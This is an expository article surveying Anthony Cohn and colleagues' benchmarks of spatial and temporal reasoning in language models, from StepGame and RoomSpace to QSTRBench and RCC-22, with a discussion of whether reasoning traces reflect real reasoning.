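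The real errors were probably not independent, because the models had to translate each story all at once. Translating one sentence at a time and checking the punctuation automatically might remove some of them. McPheat and colleagues still judged the combination to be generally better than the language model alone. With a logic program, one can also inspect the translated facts and find the mistake. By early 2025, according to AISB, Cohn was a co-investigator on a project to combine language models with a form of logic programming that handles probabilities.

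In Cohn's experiments, adding a symbolic component such as a logic program helped particular models on particular puzzles. GPT-4's 95% on StepGame shows that better prompting with a supervised search could also help a great deal. These results do not establish the stronger view, held by many researchers, that reliable reasoning requires a symbolic component.

### Rooms and diagrams

The other remedy is grounding, which means connecting words to the physical world that people perceive. Cohn's work on this has so far produced a more realistic test, but not a grounded model.

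Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, built the test, called RoomSpace, from an idea of Cohn's. They objected that benchmarks like StepGame put everything on a grid with fixed distances, while in ordinary speech "east of" says nothing about how far. They used simulation software to furnish three-dimensional rooms and then described the rooms in English. In one example, a kitchen has a fridge in the north-east corner, a counter in the north-west, a table in the centre and shelves in the south-west. The reader stands at the door in the south wall, looking in, and has to say whether the fridge could be behind the shelves. (It couldn't, because from the door it is in front of them and to the right.)

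Descriptions like this often allow several arrangements. If a lamp and a chair are both to the left of a sofa, either could be further left. Li and colleagues therefore wrote a program that searches for a layout satisfying every statement in the story and accepts an answer if at least one exists.

They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with yes-or-no questions about 100 rooms. GPT-4 did best in nearly every setting. The models did well when the story gave each object's place in the room, but had trouble when it gave only the relations between objects and they had to combine several. Accuracy fell as the number of objects rose from three to seven. It generally rose when the story stated more relations, even though this made the text longer, so length alone was not the difficulty. GPT-3.5 scored zero in one setting with six objects. Random guessing would get about half of such questions right,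 so this looks more like a fixed tendency to give one answer than failed reasoning.

The simulation makes the questions more lifelike, but it does not ground the models. They received only the text, so they had no more contact with a kitchen than with StepGame's letters. Li and colleagues note that researchers could use the pictures of the rooms to test models that accept images.

In their RCC-8 study, Cohn and Blackwell suggested going further and testing whether a model would do better if it could draw and look at its own drawings, as people do with pencil and paper. But the results may be hard to interpret. McPheat and colleagues put off adding images to their own test partly because researchers understand much less about how vision models combine what they know than about how text models do. Cohn and Blackwell's 2026 benchmark also uses only text, so the experiment with drawings remains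 to be done.

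## 2025 and 2026: reasoning models and a changed assessment

When Cohn began his tests, language models normally answered straight away. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first large reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write out intermediate steps (reasoning tokens) before it answers. As Kempt and Lavie (2026) explain in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, developers show such a model worked solutions and then reward it for producing good ones. This works particularly well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Cohn and Blackwell tested o1 and its successors in 2025 and 2026 and came to think considerably better of language models, though they still found none fully reliable.

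### Compass directions

The first of these tests reused some older questions. Cohn and Blackwell (2024), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, had generated 5,760 questions from six templates. In one template, someone is walking south along the east shore of a lake, and the model has to say which direction the lake is in (west). For a walker on the east shore of an island, the sea is to the east. The other templates involve a bandstand in the middle of a park, a road, and walkers at a lake or an island who turn back. Cohn and Blackwell used all eight compass directions, with two directions of travel for each. They also varied the grammatical person from "I" to "they" and the means of transport from walking to unicycling.

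The best of the eight models in 2024, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 0.60, where guessing would score 0.125. Cohn and Blackwell (2025) reported on 28 models in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited*, and o1 scored 0.92. They still doubted that any of the models was "truly reasoning", because the accuracy of a model that was reasoning should not depend on the means of transport or the traveller's gender. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with walking and hiking and worst with unicycling, racing and driving. It also did worse when the traveller was "she" rather than "he".

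This is a good argument, since nobody needs to know anything about unicycles to work out where a lake is. If a model does worse over hundreds of questions when they mention unicycles, it is probably relying on how often words appear together in its training text. But the argument is much weaker against o1, because nearly all of o1's remaining errors were about the road.

### The road questions

In the road template, someone is walking east along the south side of a road, and the model has to say in which direction the road is. The official answer is north, because the road is north of the walker. But a reader could easily think the question was about which way the road runs, and answer east or west. Cohn and Blackwell acknowledged the ambiguity but doubted that the wording alone could explain the low scores on this template.

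Each template produces 960 questions (8 × 2 × 10 × 6). o1 scored 0.55 on the road questions, so it got about 430 of them wrong, and its score of 0.92 overall means about 460 errors. It therefore made only about 30 errors in the 4,800 questions from the other five templates, or roughly 99% accuracy. The published scores are rounded, so the true number of errors could be anywhere from 0 to about 60. Any effect of gender or transport on o1 must come almost entirely from the road questions. Each means of transport appears in only 96 of those, and Cohn and Blackwell ran o1 just once because a run cost $458. Differences of five or ten percentage points between unicycling and walking could easily be due to chance.

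These figures don't prove that the wording caused o1's errors. Answers from another model, GPT-4.5, are better evidence. It got every road question wrong, and in 91% of them it named a direction in which the road ran. In the rest it gave an answer like "north-south", which was not one of the options. It seems to have consistently answered a different question from the one Cohn and Blackwell meant to ask.

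GPT-4.5 also got all 4,800 of the other questions right. Cohn and Blackwell found this suspicious and wondered whether OpenAI had trained the model on their benchmark, which they put online in 2024. That is possible, but a model that had learned the official answers should have got the road questions right too. A capable model that misread one template would also make mistakes only on those questions.

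### QSTRBench

In May 2026 Cohn and Blackwell released QSTRBench, a much broader test covering nine formal systems, or calculi. Six are about space, including RCC-8 and two calculi of direction, and three are about time, with relations such as "before" and "during". Of the 1,806 questions, 1,602 are about composition, 102 about converses and 102 about conceptual neighbours. Cohn and Blackwell tested 32 models on them, asking each question in a new conversation.

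The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 6% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, answered 92% correctly at high reasoning effort. Cohn and Blackwell call the improvement "extraordinary". In three runs, GPT-5.2 made no mistakes on either of the direction calculi or on the simplest calculus of time, but no model got all the RCC-8 questions right.

The intermediate steps seem to matter a great deal. GPT-5 used an average of 4,149 tokens per question and scored 0.90. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released three months later, used about 24 tokens and scored 0.22. OpenAI had designed GPT-5.1 to adjust the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the question, and it did almost no reasoning on these questions. GPT-5.2, at its default setting, used an average of 1,845 tokens and scored 0.89.

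This is probably the best evidence in QSTRBench that the high scores don't come from memory alone. GPT-5.1 presumably learned from much the same text as GPT-5. If GPT-5 had just recalled the composition tables, GPT-5.1 should have been able to recall them too, and 24 tokens is enough for most of the answers. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, though, so this was not a controlled experiment. Writing more also doesn't guarantee a good answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, used about 12,600 tokens a question and scored 0.36.

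### RCC-8 in 2023 and 2026

ChatGPT-4 got 11 of 49 RCC-8 compositions entirely right in 2023. In QSTRBench, GPT-5 answered 64 composition questions in each of three runs and made one mistake in 192 answers. The 64 include the 15 easy cases with EQ that Cohn had left out in 2023. On the original 49, GPT-5 therefore got 146 of 147 answers right, or 99%, compared with ChatGPT-4's 22%. Its one mistake came when x contains y, touching the boundary, and y lies strictly inside z. (Cohn and Blackwell report that GPT-5 left out TPPi, but TPPi is impossible in this case, so they probably mean TPP.)

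There is no sign of similar progress on conceptual neighbours. In 2023 ChatGPT-4 got four of eight answers entirely right and made five errors in the other four. GPT-5 got 11 of 24 right over three runs. Most of its wrong answers listed all the correct neighbours but added incorrect ones. GPT-5.2 never included EQ among the neighbours of PO, although two identical discs that slide together go straight from overlapping to coinciding. The 2023 run of eight answers is a very small sample, and the prompts were different, but a large improvement would probably still have shown up. Finding conceptual neighbours is also the task that most requires a model to imagine regions moving, and the literature mostly gives the answers in diagrams.

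A Greek group has confirmed the result on composition. Gardelakos, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues took advice from Cohn and Blackwell and tested seven reasoning models in *Can Large Reasoning Models Reason about Spatial Relations?* (2025). OpenAI's o3 scored 99.57% on the RCC-8 composition table and 99.41% with anonymised relations, both under the more lenient scoring from Cohn and Blackwell's 2024 study. In that study, every model had done worse at composition when the relations had invented names.

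On compass directions, though, o3's score fell from 99.66% to 62.56% when Gardelakos and colleagues anonymised the relations. They think the anonymised prompt gave the models too little background information to interpret them. If so, the drop is not good evidence that o3 relied on memory, because a person might not have known what the relations meant either.

*Benchmarking Systematic Relational Reasoning* (March 2025), an earlier test, was less favourable. It reported that many popular models, including reasoning models, struggled with its relational problems, though they did better than chance. Neither o3 nor GPT-5 had been released at the time.

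### A calculus with little to memorise

RCC-8 is a poor test of whether a model can reason without relying on memory, because researchers have written so much about it. RCC-22, which Cohn and two colleagues introduced in 1993, is much less well known. It accounts for hollows in the regions. If a rubber band is stretched around a horseshoe-shaped island, a boat in the bay is outside the island but inside the band. RCC-22 uses this distinction to split DC and EC into eight relations each, and keeps the other six relations of RCC-8.

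As a group, the models did worse on RCC-22 than on any other calculus. GPT-5.2 scored 78%, but it gave the correct answer in all three runs for only 67% of the questions. Cohn and Blackwell think this inconsistency might indicate guessing, or at least a lack of confidence. It can't be blind guessing, because an answer may contain any of about four million combinations of the 22 relations. GPT-5.2 may have narrowed the answer down to a few candidates and then sometimes picked the wrong one.

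Nobody had published the conceptual neighbours of RCC-22 before Cohn and Blackwell worked them out with a short Prolog program, so no model could have learned them from an earlier paper. GPT-5.2 got 11 of 66 right, and most of those were for relations that RCC-22 shares with RCC-8. It got about 80% right on the compositions and converses together.

Cohn and Blackwell suggest that the models' trouble with RCC-22 is partly due to how little has been written about it. They contrast it with INDU, a better-documented calculus of time with 25 relations, on which GPT-5.2 scored 98%. The contrast is suggestive, but INDU only compares the end points and lengths of intervals on a line. Reasoning about hollow shapes may simply be harder. The 80% is also hard to explain by memory alone, since Cohn and Blackwell believe they are the first to publish the RCC-22 composition table. (A table for its close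 relative RCC-23 was already available in a reasoning toolkit.)

### Swapped names, missing definitions and diagrams

Cohn and Blackwell also changed the prompts to find out what a model was relying on. They could afford to run the full set of variations only on o1, with funding from Microsoft. On RCC-8 it scored as follows:

| What o1 received | Score |
|---|---|
| The usual names with no definitions | 0.81 |
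| The usual names attached to the wrong definitions | 0.80 |
| Definitions as logical formulas in typesetting code | 0.65 |
| Diagrams with invented names | 0.53 |

The first result shows that o1 had learned the meanings of the RCC-8 relations from its training text, because it could not have learned from the prompt that "TPP" means a tangential proper part. The result does not show whether o1 had also memorized the composition table or derived it from those meanings.

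For the second, Cohn and Blackwell swapped the names, so that "TPP" now meant that y was strictly inside x. If x is TPP to y and y is TPP to z, the only possible relation under the new definitions is "TPP", whereas the ordinary table gives "TPP or NTPP". A model that recited the ordinary table would get this question and many others wrong. o1's score of 0.80 shows that it mostly used the definitions in the prompt. Cohn and Blackwell point out that memory could still have helped, because o1 may have recognised the familiar definitions under their new names. It would then have had to translate the question into the usual names, recall the answer and translate it back, which is still more than repeating a stored answer.

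The diagrams were rows of letters in which X marked a place occupied only by x, Y a place occupied only by y, and B a place occupied by both, so "YBBY" showed x strictly inside y. With the usual names, o1 did about as well on diagrams as on English definitions. It also did well with invented names when the definitions were in English. Its score fell to 0.53 only when the diagrams were combined with invented names. Cohn and Blackwell take this as some evidence that models rely on their training data and have difficulty with diagrams that people readily understand.

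The diagrams may also have misled o1, because they show regions on a line, while the official answers are for RCC-8 in general. If x touches y, y touches z, and all three are unbroken stretches of a line, then x and z cannot merely touch, because they are either at opposite ends of y or at the same end, where they overlap. The official answer includes merely touching (EC), since three countries can all border one another on a map. Someone who took the diagrams literally would leave out EC and lose the mark. The prompt did call the diagrams illustrations, so o1 could have avoided this mistake, but its score of 0.53 probably understates how well it could reason from the diagrams.

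In *RCC-8 as a Benchmark for Diagrammatic Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Blackwell and Cohn (2026) found little evidence that language models reason better when prompted to use diagrams. Models that accept images were not fully reliable at recognising the RCC-8 relations, and had particular trouble when two shapes touched at exactly one point.

### Whether strict scoring is fair

QSTRBench uses strict accuracy, which counts an answer only if it names exactly the right set of relations. In 2024 Cohn and Blackwell gave partial credit. They now consider that too generous, because an existing logic program would get every question right once someone had translated the questions for it. They argue that a language model should meet the same standard if it is to replace the program.

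That is reasonable for engineering, where one wrong entry can spoil a long chain of inferences, but a perfect score is too strict a test of whether a model reasons. People can reason, yet they sometimes chose impossible relations in the psychological study that Cohn used in 2023. QSTRBench also has no human scores for comparison, which makes its results hard to interpret.

Strict scoring also makes weak models look worse, but it doesn't exaggerate the progress since 2024 by much. The correct composition answers contain 7,844 relations in total. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers included 19% of them, along with 2,825 wrong ones. GPT-5.2's answers included 98%, along with about 245 wrong ones.

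### Reasoning or simulated reasoning

Cohn's overall verdict has changed along with the scores. In 2023 he expected language models to keep struggling with complex spatial tasks for the foreseeable future. In their 2026 paper on diagrams, Blackwell and Cohn write that the best models answer composition questions "remarkably well". In QSTRBench, Cohn and Blackwell say they fully expect AI systems to improve, and that language models demonstrate "a capacity for reasoning – or at least simulating reasoning".

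This wording leaves open whether simulated reasoning is real reasoning. Kempt and Lavie, a philosopher and a language-technology researcher, hold that it is. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity. People often do this by following steps they learned from others, without fully grasping the principles behind them. In their view, a model that writes out steps, finds a mistake and corrects it is reasoning in the same sense, even if it doesn't understand what it is doing. They want to drop the "stochastic parrot" comparison because a parrot gains no information from its own utterances. They concede that this kind of reasoning is brittle and prone to common-sense errors, because the models lack grounding.

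Much of this depends on the definition. Someone who thinks reasoning requires understanding will reject it and prefer the second half of Cohn's sentence. But Kempt and Lavie are right that a process can differ from human thought without being worse at solving problems. Cohn's tests measure how well the models solve problems, so they can't show whether the models understand anything.

Kempt and Lavie's argument also assumes that a model's written steps contribute to its answers, which some researchers doubt. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay from July 2026, describes several experiments on this. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. Researchers at New York University found that rows of dots could work in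 place of readable steps. In another study, 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the steps mainly help a model retrieve something suitable from its training, a process somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning. Most of this evidence comes from smaller or older models, and the researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that it might not apply to the latest ones.

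These doubts also apply to Cohn's use of token counts. In the 2025 compass study, Cohn and Blackwell used the number of tokens as a measure of reasoning effort. o1 used more tokens for directions like north-east than for north, and they suggested that this was because north-east combines two directions. In QSTRBench, GPT-5.2 used an average of 132 reasoning tokens on RCC-8 questions involving EQ and 1,267 on those involving TPPi. If dots can sometimes replace sentences in a model's reasoning, such counts may still show how much computation a question took, but not whether the computation followed the logic of the question. The counts also aren't always comparable between companies. QSTRBench's cost figures give only about 25 output tokens a question for Grok 4, one of the best models, probably because its developer, xAI, counts reasoning tokens separately.

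o1 had to use the new definitions to score 0.80 with the names swapped, whether or not its written steps accurately describe how it used them.

### Newer models

The newest model in QSTRBench dates from December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in one attempt. In 2025, Apple researchers found that the accuracy of reasoning models could collapse under surprisingly simple conditions, but Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have this weakness. We can't tell from this how newer models would do on the neighbours of RCC-22, but we shouldn't assume that they still make GPT-5.2's mistakes.
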